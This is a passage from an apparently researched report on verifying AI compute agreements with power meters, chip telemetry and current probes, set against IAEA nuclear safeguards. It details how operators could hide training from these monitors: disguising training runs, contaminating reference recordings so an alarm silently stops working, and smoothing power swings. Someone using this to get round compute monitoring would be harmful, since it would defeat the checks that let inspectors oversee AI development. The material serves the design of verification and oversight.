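| Power meter, with the declared number format checked | 1.16 |
| Inspectors rerun the declared work and know the chip's clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as a measured piece of a real AI model | 0.071 |
| Overhead is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

Inspectors can measure how much energy the declared work needs by rerunning it on their own chips, so they no longer have to allow for the whole range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. They still need a margin for differences between their chips and the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assumed 0.05 picojoules per operation, which seems reasonable for chips of the same model, since three other A100s gave results within 2–3% of the original. For different hardware they considered a margin of 0.2 picojoules, which raises the bound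 from 0.34 to about 0.54.

Zand and colleagues found that two clusters of supposedly identical B200s differed by up to 14% in speed on the same model. They compared speed rather than energy per operation, but the result suggests that inspectors should test how well measurements from one cluster transfer to another before relying on a margin of a few per cent.

An unknown clock speed is a bigger obstacle. A chip running at a higher clock speed generally needs a higher voltage, which raises the energy per operation. If inspectors don't know the operator's clock speed, rerunning the work barely lowers the bound, which stays at about 1. They might learn the speed from a secured reading on the chip, a rule that fixes the clock, or an antenna beside the rack. None of these methods is ready for use, so inspectors cannot yet lower the bound even to 0.34.

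The bound also depends on what the hidden work is. The original figure of 0.51 picojoules per operation came from multiplying zeros, which computes nothing useful. For a more realistic figure, Kimpson and colleagues measured a block of Pythia-6.9B, a small language model, processing real text. It needed at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times as much, so the same unexplained energy would be enough for only about a fifth as many operations.

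This lowers the bound to 0.071, the largest proportional drop in the table, but it depends on a condition that inspectors cannot check. They don't know what the hidden work would be, and other useful calculations might need less energy than the two configurations of the Pythia block that Kimpson and colleagues measured.

The last step excludes the overhead of a cold chip, because a chip working throughout the period can't be cold. This narrows the overhead range from 41 to 31 watts and gives the final bound of 0.059. About 70% of what remains comes from uncertainty about the overhead. If inspectors could measure the overhead directly and trust the result, the bound would fall to 0.030.

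Even 0.059 could be a lot of computing in a large cluster. If that figure held for every chip in a cluster of 100,000 A100s, the hidden work could reach nearly 6 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, more than half the old US reporting threshold. At 0.41, it would be about four times the threshold. Plutonium accounting has the same problem at a big plant, where a small percentage error can be a large amount of plutonium.

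Nobody has shown that the single-chip figures hold for a cluster. Thousands of chips share power supplies and cooling, and the operator can divide the declared work among them in many ways. Kimpson and colleagues leave open the question of the bound for a whole facility.

### Trusting the meter and the declaration

Every figure in the table assumes a perfect meter that nobody can falsify. The section after next covers how to secure the meter. The tests used the A100's built-in energy counter, for which NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure. Kimpson and colleagues took the 5% allowance from NVIDIA's figure for much older chips. A separate meter on the power cable would not depend on the operator's chip or software, but it would also measure power conversion losses and some of the power used for cooling. That would widen the overhead range and raise the bound.

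The calculation also assumes that the declared work really ran, which a power meter can't confirm. In the invented example, a reading of 1,100 joules meant the cluster could have run up to 500 trillion undeclared operations in addition to the declared 400 trillion. If the declared operations had never run, all the energy above the minimum overhead could have gone to undeclared ones, raising the limit to 900 trillion.

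Inspectors would therefore need to verify the declaration separately, perhaps by rerunning parts of the work or requiring a cryptographic proof. Baker and colleagues expected in 2025 that operators could probably get around checks based on external sensors until researchers had made substantial progress. One of the open problems they listed was predicting how much power a declared job should use on a given cluster.

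### Operations leave nothing behind to measure

Solution that leaves a tank in a reprocessing plant has to go somewhere, and inspectors can look for it there. If their monitoring equipment fails overnight, they can still measure and sample what is in the tanks the next morning.

Computing operations are not conserved the way nuclear material is. Once a chip has performed an operation, there is no stock of operations to count and no equivalent of a second vessel whose contents should have risen. The energy is conserved, but it ends up as heat, which is the same whether or not the work was declared. A training run leaves a trained model, but the operator can copy or move that file, and its size does not show how much computing went into it.

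A chip's metered energy is like the volume of solution in a tank, and its operations per joule are like the plutonium concentration, which inspectors get from a sample. The nearest equivalent to taking a sample is rerunning the declared work, but inspectors can't rerun work they haven't been told about, whereas they can sample a tank even if they suspect that someone has changed its contents.

### A closer match: the power of a research reactor

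The IAEA already uses energy measurements to calculate an upper limit on what a research reactor could have produced. Burr and colleagues list both this power monitoring and tank monitoring as examples of process monitoring. The comparison with AI chips is only an analogy, and neither Kimpson and colleagues nor the safeguards specialists cited here make it.

A reactor makes plutonium when uranium in its fuel, or in a separate target placed near the core, absorbs neutrons. At higher power, a reactor produces more neutrons and so can make more plutonium. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* describes a monitor that measures the temperature and flow of the water in the reactor's main cooling loop, then calculates the heat output and the total energy produced. For example, if the loop carries 600 kg of water a second and the reactor warms it by 10 °C, the reactor is producing about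 25 megawatts of heat.

Inspectors compare the result with the operator's declaration. *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards for Research Reactors* (Reid, Anzelon and Budlong-Sylvester, 2016) points out that many reactors can run above their official power rating, or for more hours than the operator declares. Measuring the power lets inspectors detect this and calculate an upper limit on how much plutonium the reactor could have produced.

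Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm report in *Safeguards at research reactors* that a reactor below about 25 megawatts can't make a significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, in a year. A reactor running at 25 megawatts for a year produces 9,125 megawatt-days of heat, so the threshold implies a maximum of roughly 0.9 g of plutonium per megawatt-day. At that rate, a reactor that ran at 10 megawatts for 200 days could have made no more than about 1.8 kg. The real maximum depends on the reactor's design, but inspectors can calculate it.

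Each fission releases about the same amount of energy and only two or three neutrons, so physics limits how much plutonium a reactor can make for a given amount of heat. Chips have no comparable constant. The energy per operation varied by a factor of 25 on a single A100, and engineers try to reduce it with every new design. Plutonium is also a physical product, so inspectors can look for it afterwards, for instance by taking swipe samples in the shielded rooms where someone might have extracted it.

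Monitoring a reactor's heat output doesn't show whether the neutrons went into declared research or an undeclared target. Curtis, Gitau and colleagues (2013) write in *Opportunities for Process Monitoring Techniques at Delayed Access Facilities* that targets are particularly hard to detect in small reactors, many of which have no pumped cooling loop where inspectors could attach the monitor. Small reactors may also run briefly and irregularly, which makes unusual operation hard to recognise.

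Inspectors therefore use power readings together with cameras, seals and visits. The IAEA's *Verifying the Research* explains that the estimate of plutonium production also helps them decide how often to inspect. Power meters on AI clusters could similarly show which sites need a closer look, even if they couldn't settle whether a site had broken the rules.

Power monitoring can also confirm that a reactor is shut down, and this use might transfer best to AI. If an agreement required some chips to stay switched off, inspectors would not need to know the energy per operation, because a chip without power can't compute. An agreement that let the chips idle would be much harder to check, because on an A100 the uncertainty about overhead alone leaves room for hidden work equal to 26% of the chip's capacity.

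## Can power and utilization readings reveal what an AI cluster is running?

Kimpson and colleagues' energy bound depends only on the total energy used over a period, not on when the chips drew it. A chip that averages 370 watts might draw that much steadily or swing between high and low power every second. Training and inference differ in this timing, so inspectors may be able to tell what kind of work is running even when they can't tell how much.

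### Why training leaves a rhythm

Training repeats the same step over and over. In each step, the model makes predictions on a batch of examples (the forward pass). The chip then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change (the backward pass) and changes the parameters (the update). Inference needs only the forward pass. During the update, the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory and does little arithmetic, so it briefly draws less power.

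A large training run adds a stronger pattern. Thousands of chips each work on their own share of the examples, and they must combine their results before any of them can start the next step. Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA measured production clusters and found that a chip can draw close to its maximum power while it calculates and close to its idle power while it exchanges results (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025, *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*). Because all the chips pause together, the whole building's demand drops. The power draw of a job on 50,000 chips might fall from 35 megawatts to 7, according to *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026).

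In the production run that Choukse and colleagues analysed, most of the power fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. Power fluctuates more slowly in other runs, and Jensen and colleagues show one whose largest dips came about every 22 seconds. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows a similar square wave, with power dropping regularly on all eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter model. Chips also pause occasionally to save a copy of the model. Engineers have studied these power swings mainly because they can damage generators and other grid equipment.

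Inference draws power less regularly than training. A chip answering users' questions draws more power while it reads a prompt and less while it generates the answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes chips shifting rapidly between these two states and idling, so a site's demand depends on how the shifts combine across many chips. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states that inference does not create electrical patterns like those of training. That is probably true of most services, but a service that processes requests in regular batches could have its own regular pattern.

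### Where to take the readings

Researchers tested three places to look for these patterns in 2026:

| Source of readings | Readings per second | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters built into the chip | 1 | Show utilization, memory and temperature as well as power | Pass through software that the operator controls |
| Probe clamped to the chip's power cable | 200,000 to 10 million | Inspectors can own it, and it catches very brief events | Shows only current, and needs access to the chip's cables |
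| Meter on a rack or building | 2 to 20 | One meter can cover many chips | Mixes all their signals together |

Built-in counters are the equivalent of Rokkasho's split signals, and an external probe is closer to the independent gauges on the 12 key vessels.

### Nine counters, read once a second

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine counters that NVIDIA chips already provide. They measure how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction. Reading them doesn't noticeably slow the chip and doesn't reveal the model's parameters or training data.

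The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip types, from a laptop processor to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as video processing and scientific calculation. They divided the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features of each, such as the average power and how regularly the power pattern repeated. A random forest, a program in which hundreds of decision trees vote on the answer, then learned to label each window as training or not.

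The features that track changes over time matter because a reading from a single moment can mislead. In a separate test of 286 kinds of non-training work, 35% had a ratio of arithmetic to data movement within the normal range for training, so a high utilization reading alone is poor evidence of training.

The detector was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. If that false-alarm rate applied to every 30-second window, a chip that did no training would set off about 88 false alarms a day. The errors probably cluster in a few unusual kinds of work, which means many chips would set off fewer. Inspectors could also reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold, but they would then miss more training.

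The detector worked well on a new chip type if it had been trained on several others. When the researchers left one type out of the training data, the detector was still at least 99.4% accurate on ordinary runs on that type. But a detector trained on a single consumer chip was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips.

Rahman and Tajdari also ran five rounds in which they tried to hide training from their own detector and then improved the detector. Its average accuracy was 95.2% on disguises it had not been trained on, or 92.2% when they included disguises designed by someone who had studied the detector. It caught 43% of one group of those designed disguises and 87% of another. Once it was trained on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time.

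The lower figures seem more relevant to an agreement, because a state would not send inspectors examples of its disguise in advance. Before the researchers updated the detector for the last round, it caught as little as 6% of some disguised work. But when training used several chips in one server, the detector caught at least 99.6% of disguised work it had not seen, partly because chips that train together have to exchange a lot of data.

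All these results rely on unaltered counters. Rahman and Tajdari checked the power counter against a smart plug during 49 runs on a desktop computer, and for ordinary work the two readings rose and fell by almost the same number of watts. But that shows only that an unaltered counter is fairly accurate. An operator could report old readings from permitted work while the chip did something else, and a better classifier would not detect the substitution.

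The outside meter also measured power used by the rest of the computer, which the chip's counters could not. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than the chip reported. For some disguised runs, the difference was 180 to 230 watts because the rest of the computer was also under heavy load. Inspectors with both readings could notice the larger difference.

### A probe on the power cable

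Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the operator's software by clamping a Rogowski probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. The probe is a coil that senses the magnetic field of a changing current. It follows rapid changes very well but can't measure a steady current, so it can't be used to total energy use.

The researchers made 930 five-second recordings, at about 10 million readings a second, of 17 language models and 25 non-AI conditions, including an idle chip. The models had 4 to 21 billion parameters, and each was recorded doing inference and three kinds of training. The detector sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models excluded from its training data. Labeling every recording "training" would have been 55% accurate. The detector's macro-averaged F1 score,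 which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.955. This score gives the three classes equal weight, even though training had the most recordings.

The very high sampling rate mattered little. Accuracy was still nearly 95% at about 38,000 readings a second, because almost all of the useful signal lies below 20,000 cycles a second. The clearest sign of training was the update, which shows up as a short, quiet stretch between noisier ones and appeared in every training recording.

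Gargiulo and Kulp then tested four disguises, each of which slowed training by between 28% and 69%. For each disguise, they used a detector trained on the other three. It caught at least 99% of recordings for three of the disguises, but 48% to 88% for the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the update specifically raised this to at least 98%. The researchers wrote the rule after seeing which disguise worked best, so this result doesn't show how well the detector would catch a new one.

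A more basic limit is that the inference recordings covered only prompt reading, not token generation. A detector can separate training from prompt reading very accurately and still might not recognize an ordinary chatbot, which also generates tokens.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, rebuilt two such detectors from Gargiulo and Kulp's data, one with examples of disguised training and one without, and tested them on new recordings, also from an H200. Neither mistook token generation for training, but the first labelled every window of prompt reading as training, and the second missed one disguised run completely. The rebuilt detectors were not exact copies, and reached 91% accuracy on the original recordings instead of 97%. Even so, inspectors could not have known beforehand which of the two mistakes to expect.

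### Comparing a chip with its declared work

These detectors have to learn to recognize training in every form an operator might give it. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed recording the signals of permitted work instead. The operator would run its usual approved jobs while inspectors used temporary access to the code to confirm what was running and recorded the chips' signals. The inspectors could then give up their access to the code. After that, they would compare new readings with the recordings and investigate any mismatch.

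This declared-work check should be harder to fool, because hidden training has to look like the declared job, not just unlike training. Baker and colleagues describe a variant in which inspectors make the recordings on their own similar chips. That keeps the operator away from the recordings, but it works only if the two sets of chips behave alike, and someone might have tampered with the inspectors' hardware before it reached them.

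Kimpson tested the original version in November 2026 on one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was token generation, prompt reading and idling. A current probe took about 200,000 readings a second for 23.4 hours in total.

The software divided the readings into five-second windows and calculated 25 features of each, none of which depended on the signal's overall strength. It then scored the windows with an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits them into groups by picking a feature and a dividing value at random. An unusual window takes fewer splits to separate from the rest, so it gets a higher score.

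The reference consisted of two separate sets of recordings, both of declared work. Kimpson used the example recordings to train the software to recognize declared work, and the threshold recordings to set the score above which it would flag a window. Kimpson set this threshold so that 5% of the second set would exceed it.

The software had been given no examples of AI training, but it flagged at least 99.9% of windows of training with each of five methods of disguising it. In recordings from a separate day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of token-generation windows and 0.1% of idle windows.

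Kimpson also ran the check as a continuous monitor, with a new five-second window starting every second and an alarm whenever three of the last five windows looked wrong. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, which lasted from about 5 seconds to 4 minutes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. (In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, probably left over from the one before, and the delay figure excludes these.)

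The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The chip generated tokens for less than half an hour, and the monitor raised no alarms in that time. So short a test can't rule out a true rate of about six false alarms an hour during token generation. The test that day included no prompt reading. Even at one false alarm per 8.8 hours, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

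The check also worked by a fairly small margin. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and everything else between 0.66 and 0.71. The threshold was 0.629, and the hidden run that looked most like declared work never scored below 0.658. Kimpson estimated a range for how much the threshold might have varied by chance, and its upper end was 0.641. Hidden training would still have scored above that, but a different chip or a busier service might leave less room. Kimpson also didn't test the detector against an operator who adjusts a disguise to beat it, as Rahman and Tajdari had done with theirs.

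### Good and bad reference recordings

With this method, inspectors are only as well protected as their recordings are complete and honest. Kimpson tested what happens when they are not:

| Example recordings | Threshold recordings | Hidden episodes | Declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token generation, prompt reading, idle | Token generation, idle | All 188 caught | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Token generation only | Token generation only | 164 of 188 began during an alarm | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
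| Token generation only | Token generation, idle | All 188 missed | No alarms |

In the second row, the inspectors forgot to record an idle chip. Nobody cheated, but the software doesn't recognize idling, so the alarm is on almost constantly while the chip is idle. The monitor is useless in this state, but the inspectors can see that something is wrong and make the missing recording.

The case in the third row is much more dangerous. The inspectors left idling out of the examples but included it when they set the threshold, so idle windows got very high scores. Because the threshold has to sit above most of the scores in the set used to choose it, it rose from 0.57 to 0.79. Hidden training scored below that, so the monitor stopped raising alarms, and from the outside it looked the same as one that was working perfectly.

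A dishonest operator could cause the same kind of silent failure by training while the inspectors are making their recordings. If the training gets into the threshold recordings, it raises the threshold. Since 5% of those recordings may exceed the threshold, training can have a large effect when it makes up only about 5% of them. In Kimpson's test, adding 18 windows of training to 340 honest ones reduced detection of the most difficult hidden run to zero. If the training gets into the examples, the software learns to treat it as normal. A 7% share of the examples was enough to hide an ordinary full training run, but hiding the most difficult run took about 60%.

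In both cases, the monitor flags declared work less often than before, so the problem doesn't show up as false alarms. If the monitor never raises an alarm, that could mean either that the operator is honest or that the monitor isn't working.

Inspectors can test whether a monitor works by running a known training job and checking whether the monitor flags it. Kimpson's working monitor flagged 100% of such training windows, while the silent monitor in the table flagged 0.17%, so a single test run would have shown that the silent one wasn't working.

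But a monitor can pass a test run and still miss hidden training. When training had contaminated 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, the threshold rose enough that the monitor missed the difficult hidden run every time, yet it still flagged more than 99.6% of ordinary training. Test runs therefore have to include work that resembles the declared work as closely as hidden training might. Inspectors still need to think about disguises to design those tests, though they don't have to build them into the detector.

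Even an honest reference recording may not match the same kind of work on other days. When Kimpson used about four minutes of token generation from one day as the reference, the software flagged 29% of token generation from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. With the full reference, which included recordings from several days, it flagged only 5 of 850 windows, each the first of a run. Inspectors would need to make recordings on several days, either over repeated visits or during one longer stay.

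### How this compares with a tank's signature

The declared-work check is much like comparing a tank's readings with its reference signature. With either method, inspectors don't have to anticipate every way of cheating, but they do need the operator to have a routine.

Contaminated recordings have a parallel in the tanks too. If someone stole material during the transfers used to correct a calibration error, the loss would look like part of that error. Kimpson makes a similar comparison to nuclear warhead verification, in which inspectors compare a warhead with a "template" from one they believe to be genuine. The hard part is showing that the warhead used for the template was genuine.

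Inspectors can learn more from a departure from a tank's signature, however, because it is measured in litres and kilograms. They can see whether 4 litres are missing or 400, and check whether the solution turned up in the next tank. They can't do the same with a high score in Kimpson's check. Ordinary training, hidden training and unrelated non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so inspectors could not tell from the score which of them had run, let alone how much. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. It was right to flag undeclared work, but an inspector who took every alarm as a sign of training would often be wrong. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under IAEA safeguards, which leads to an investigation but is not itself a finding that someone broke the rules.

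A tank's signature also has a physical order, because the tank has to fill before it can empty. Kimpson's software evaluates each window independently of the ones before it. A tank keeps its shape and pipes for decades, whereas an AI company might change its model or serving software every few weeks. Each change could require inspectors to return and watch a new reference being recorded.

### Looking for the rhythm from outside the building

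Clamping a probe to every chip in a large cluster would be a huge job. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses simulated power readings to study whether inspectors could detect training from a single meter on the whole facility.

The simulated cluster used about 90% of its peak power for one main job, either training or inference, and the rest for small training and fine-tuning jobs. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model.) When the main job was training, it repeated its training step 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. The rate drifted, as it does in real clusters, where every chip must wait for the slowest one and temperature and network traffic affect the speed.

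A test that looks for one fixed rhythm works badly under these conditions. It caught 98% of training when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it wandered by about 0.4 cycles a second. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a tracker developed for following the sound of submarines and other vessels. It cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strong each of 23 possible rhythms is in every frame. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

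score = average of (log of the rhythm's strength compared with the frame's median − penalty for changing rhythm)

Suppose the training rhythm is ten times as strong as the median in every frame. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so a perfectly steady rhythm scores 2.3. Each move to a neighbouring rhythm subtracts 1 point from that frame's score. If the rhythm moves by one place in half of the frames, the average score falls to about 1.8, still well above the alarm threshold of about 0.9. In inference, the strongest rhythm changes at random, so a path either includes weak rhythms or incurs many penalties. One simulated inference example scored 0.73.

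When the operator did not try to hide training runs, the tracker detected at least 96% of them, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows. Two meter readings a second were enough, but detection fell to 33% at one reading a second. The built-in counters in Rahman and Tajdari's study would therefore be too slow for this method, although they were fast enough for a classifier that also used memory and utilization data.

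Under the strongest concealment that Kimpson and colleagues tried, the software missed training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. A real training run lasts much longer than five minutes, so they also worked out how to combine the windows. For each window, the software calculates p, roughly the share of honest windows that would score at least as high, and multiplies a running total by 1/(2√p). A window whose score only 1 in 100 honest windows would match multiplies the total by 5, while a completely unremarkable one halves it. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 1,000. Five windows in a row at the 1-in-100 level would be enough, since 5⁵ is 3,125.

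Like the cumulative-sum test for tanks, this method picks up weak evidence that keeps recurring. It flagged 44% of the concealed runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day-long run. It missed the other 13%, and for nearly all of those the evidence did not build up on average, so watching for longer would probably not have helped.

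When the researchers concealed the training of a small, 30-million-parameter model this way, it needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality. Whether a frontier model would need as much extra computing is unknown. A state that badly wanted to hide a training run might accept a similar increase, but it would need almost twice as many chips or almost twice as much time, and either would give inspectors other chances to notice.

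### False rhythms and flattened ones

The tracker finds a regular cycle, but loads other than training can produce one too. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five such loads with a rhythm similar to training, including a steady stream of inference requests and a power controller switching back and forth. They tested three detectors more elaborate than the tracker, and each one labelled at least 97% of the recordings of each load as training. A better detector would not solve this, because no detector can tell two jobs apart from their power records if those records are the same.

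An honest operator could therefore come under suspicion for processing requests in regular batches. The measured power of a real A100 also contained a slow cycle from the card's power management, within the range the tracker searches. This should matter less on a large cluster, because the cards' controllers aren't synchronized and their cycles partly cancel.

The tracker can also miss real training because it only searches for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. That range would exclude the 22-second dips that Jensen and colleagues show. Inspectors could also search for slower rhythms, but they would need longer frames.

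A bigger difficulty may be that the electricity industry wants to eliminate these swings. Jensen and colleagues built a prototype with a battery and filters that turns an 80% drop in a rack's power into a gradual change over tens of seconds. If data centres install such equipment to protect the grid, a meter on the grid side could miss the rhythm even when the operator isn't trying to hide it. Inspectors could instead put the meter between the equipment and the chips, or measure the battery, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. In some designs they would have to go back inside the racks to do this, so a single outdoor meter would no longer be enough.

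### Many chips, varied services and real buildings

Nobody has yet tested these methods on anything like a frontier training cluster. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson each measured a single chip. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips, all in one server. The facility study models a whole building, but its readings are simulated.

Training could be easier to detect when it uses more chips. One busy A100 drew about 370 watts, and the training rhythm changed that by only a few watts because the chip didn't have to wait for others. When thousands of chips pause together, the power draw swings by many megawatts. But a large site may also run hundreds of unrelated jobs behind one meter, and some of them might be training that an agreement permits. The rhythm doesn't show how large a run is, so inspectors could not use it to tell whether a permitted run had grown past its limit.

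The variety of services is probably the hardest problem for the declared-work check. Kimpson's reference covered one small model in three states. A commercial site might serve dozens of models to users whose demands change by the hour, and its reference would have to include all of those models and patterns of use. The more kinds of work the reference includes, the easier it may be for hidden training to resemble one of them. Kimpson did not test how quickly the check gets worse as more kinds of work are declared.

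The simulation has a similar weakness. The researchers based its training signal on published measurements, but had to devise the inference signal themselves and had no real readings to check it against. The 1% false-alarm rate depends on that signal being realistic. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real multi-chip training with an external meter, but say they don't currently have the hardware. Companies that run large clusters already record such data, as Choukse and colleagues' paper shows, but facility-scale measurements are generally proprietary.

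## What would inspectors need in order to monitor an AI site this way?

A power meter is of little use unless inspectors know how many chips it covers, whether the operator can power those chips through another cable, and whether a second cluster is running in an undeclared building. Published proposals for checking compliance with AI agreements therefore combine the meter with other measures. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, and four include sensors or other monitoring devices outside the chips.

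### What goes with the meter

Baker and colleagues propose using power sensors and also re-running samples of the declared work. The samples would be re-run in a "trusted cluster", where the inspectors supply and guard the computers and the operator controls what information leaves the room.

Their simplest use of a meter is to count chip-hours, which only requires knowing which chips are active. Suppose 1,000 chips work for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. Each can perform up to 1,000 trillion operations a second, and the best anyone has achieved on this kind of work is 50% of that. The operator declares 1.08 × 10²⁴ operations. At 50% efficiency they would take 600,000 chip-hours, so 120,000 are unexplained. (These figures are invented.)

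Those hours might hide undeclared work, but an honest operator whose software reached only 42% would leave the same gap. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators improve their software. The opposite error is more dangerous, because an operator that secretly reached 60% would need only 500,000 chip-hours for the declared work and could hide 100,000 chip-hours of undeclared work within the 600,000 that inspectors had accepted.

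*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, starts with a chip inventory. Inspectors would visit, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. The proposal would also limit how much data can flow between groups of chips, to rule out large training runs. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge updates, whereas chips that answer questions mainly receive and send text.

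For one large language model, Scher and Thiergart estimate that a group of 128 chips would exchange 131 gigabytes a second in each direction during ordinary training. Text inference needs about 85 kilobytes a second, roughly 1.5 million times less. Newer training methods might need only a ten-thousandth of the usual traffic, which is still 13 megabytes a second. An illustrative limit of 125 kilobytes a second would allow text inference but make joint training impractically slow. Loading the model would take 75 days at that rate, so the limit would have to be lifted occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Image and video generation might also need more than the limit allows.

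Baker and colleagues would instead record samples of the traffic between chips and compare them with the declared work. The most thorough version would require new hardware, because the fastest connections are proprietary or built into the same package as the chip.

Koopmanschap and Barten would combine continuous access for inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and re-running of workloads. If doubts remain, the operator has to switch the chips off. They expect this to be enough to control known sites. That is probably right, but mostly because of the shutdown requirement, which would work even if the power signatures turned out to be useless.

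### How soon could it work?

Scher and Thiergart made rough estimates in November 2024:

| Measure | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Unplug the site | High | Under 1 year |
| Limit data flow between groups of chips | High | Under 2 years |
| Compare chip signals with recordings of approved work | High | Under 2 years |
| Re-run samples of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Put a secure processor beside each chip, in a tamper-proof case | Medium | 2–5 years |

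The two years that Scher and Thiergart forecast for comparing signals ended in November 2026, the month Kimpson published a test on a single chip. This suggests that the method is still far from use at a working site, though the forecast didn't quite fail, because it assumed strong government support.

Baker and colleagues are more cautious about power readings. They think using the readings to distinguish training from inference is too coarse to be more than a supplement, and see more promise in comparing them in detail with particular declared jobs. They expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be ready first. Scher and Thiergart also rate those highly, and stress that giving inspectors more access can often make up for immature technology.

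### Chips in undeclared buildings

Even a perfect meter covers only the chips connected to it. Inspectors could follow Rokkasho, a single large plant, from its early designs, but AI chips can be spread over many ordinary-looking buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can find most sites with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100s, an NVIDIA chip from 2022, unless someone is hiding them. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

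Electricity companies' records have the same weakness. Only an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, so inspectors could plausibly check each one. But a container drawing 0.1 megawatts would be hidden among millions of mid-size commercial customers.

A site near the 10,000-chip limit could still matter. An H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Running at 40% of that speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the old US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a little under ten months. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if their operators actively conceal them.

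For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for buildings, and Baker and colleagues propose something similar. Tracking works best for new chips. Of 20.2 million AI chips already produced, researchers had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, but would still leave around a million unaccounted for.

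### Owning and placing the sensors

For AI, Kimpson assumes that inspectors own the probe and the operator can't touch it. This is stricter than the arrangement at Rokkasho, where inspectors use a mix of independent and shared gauges.

Operators would need protection too, because a device beside an AI chip might contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest a simple device with no internet connection, built to a design that both sides have examined. The operator could scan the devices and take apart a random sample. Inspectors would then read the stored data on site while the operator watched, as the IAEA does with some of its equipment. Agreeing on these arrangements would probably be harder than agreeing on a pressure gauge for a tank, which is less likely to be used for spying.

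The number of meters inspectors need depends on where they measure power. A few ordinary electricity meters could cover a whole site, but they would also measure cooling and other equipment. Metering each server in a cluster of 100,000 chips, with eight chips per server, would take 12,500 meters. Metering each chip would take 100,000, and precise measurements might require redesigning the server to fit a meter between each chip and its power supply.

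Even a sensor on every chip can miss some of the power the chips use. Kimpson's probe measured the current in the card's power cable but not the current the card drew through its slot in the computer. Rokkasho's independent gauges have a similar weakness, because they depend on the operator's dip tubes. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and to check whether the metered power is consistent with the cooling equipment.

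Maintenance should be much easier than in a sealed tank cell, because a technician can walk up to a server.

### Sealing them

AI sensors would need much the same protection as Rokkasho's: cases that show signs of tampering, cameras, and inspections of a random sample.

The large number of chips helps inspectors catch tampering. Suppose an operator has tampered with 1,000 of 100,000 sensors, and checking a sensor always reveals whether it was tampered with. If inspectors check 300 at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000. A hidden run on thousands of chips would involve tampering with many sensors, while at Rokkasho a single false gauge might hide a large loss. The advantage disappears if a few meters cover the whole site, since the operator would then have only a few devices to corrupt.

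### Who watches the recordings?

Inspectors would have to witness the reference recordings for a declared-work check, as they witnessed the calibration of Tokai's tank. This would be harder with software than with water weighed into a tank. Scher and Thiergart warn that even inspectors with access to the code might struggle to be sure it was the code actually running.

Inspectors would also need to return often, whereas a tank's calibration can last for years. Under Scher and Thiergart's proposal, inspectors need access again whenever the operator introduces work with a new signature. If a site declared 20 kinds of work and each changed every two months, inspectors would have to record ten new references a month, each ideally over several days.

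A new type of chip would also need new references, since the same program can draw power differently on different hardware. A change in the number of chips might need them too. Scher and Thiergart ask whether one model would produce the same signature on 16 chips as on 128, and leave this to experiment. They expect a large share of chips to run a fairly small number of popular models, which would limit the work of collecting references. This kind of monitoring seems much less suited to a research cluster where engineers try something new every day.

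### What the readings could give away

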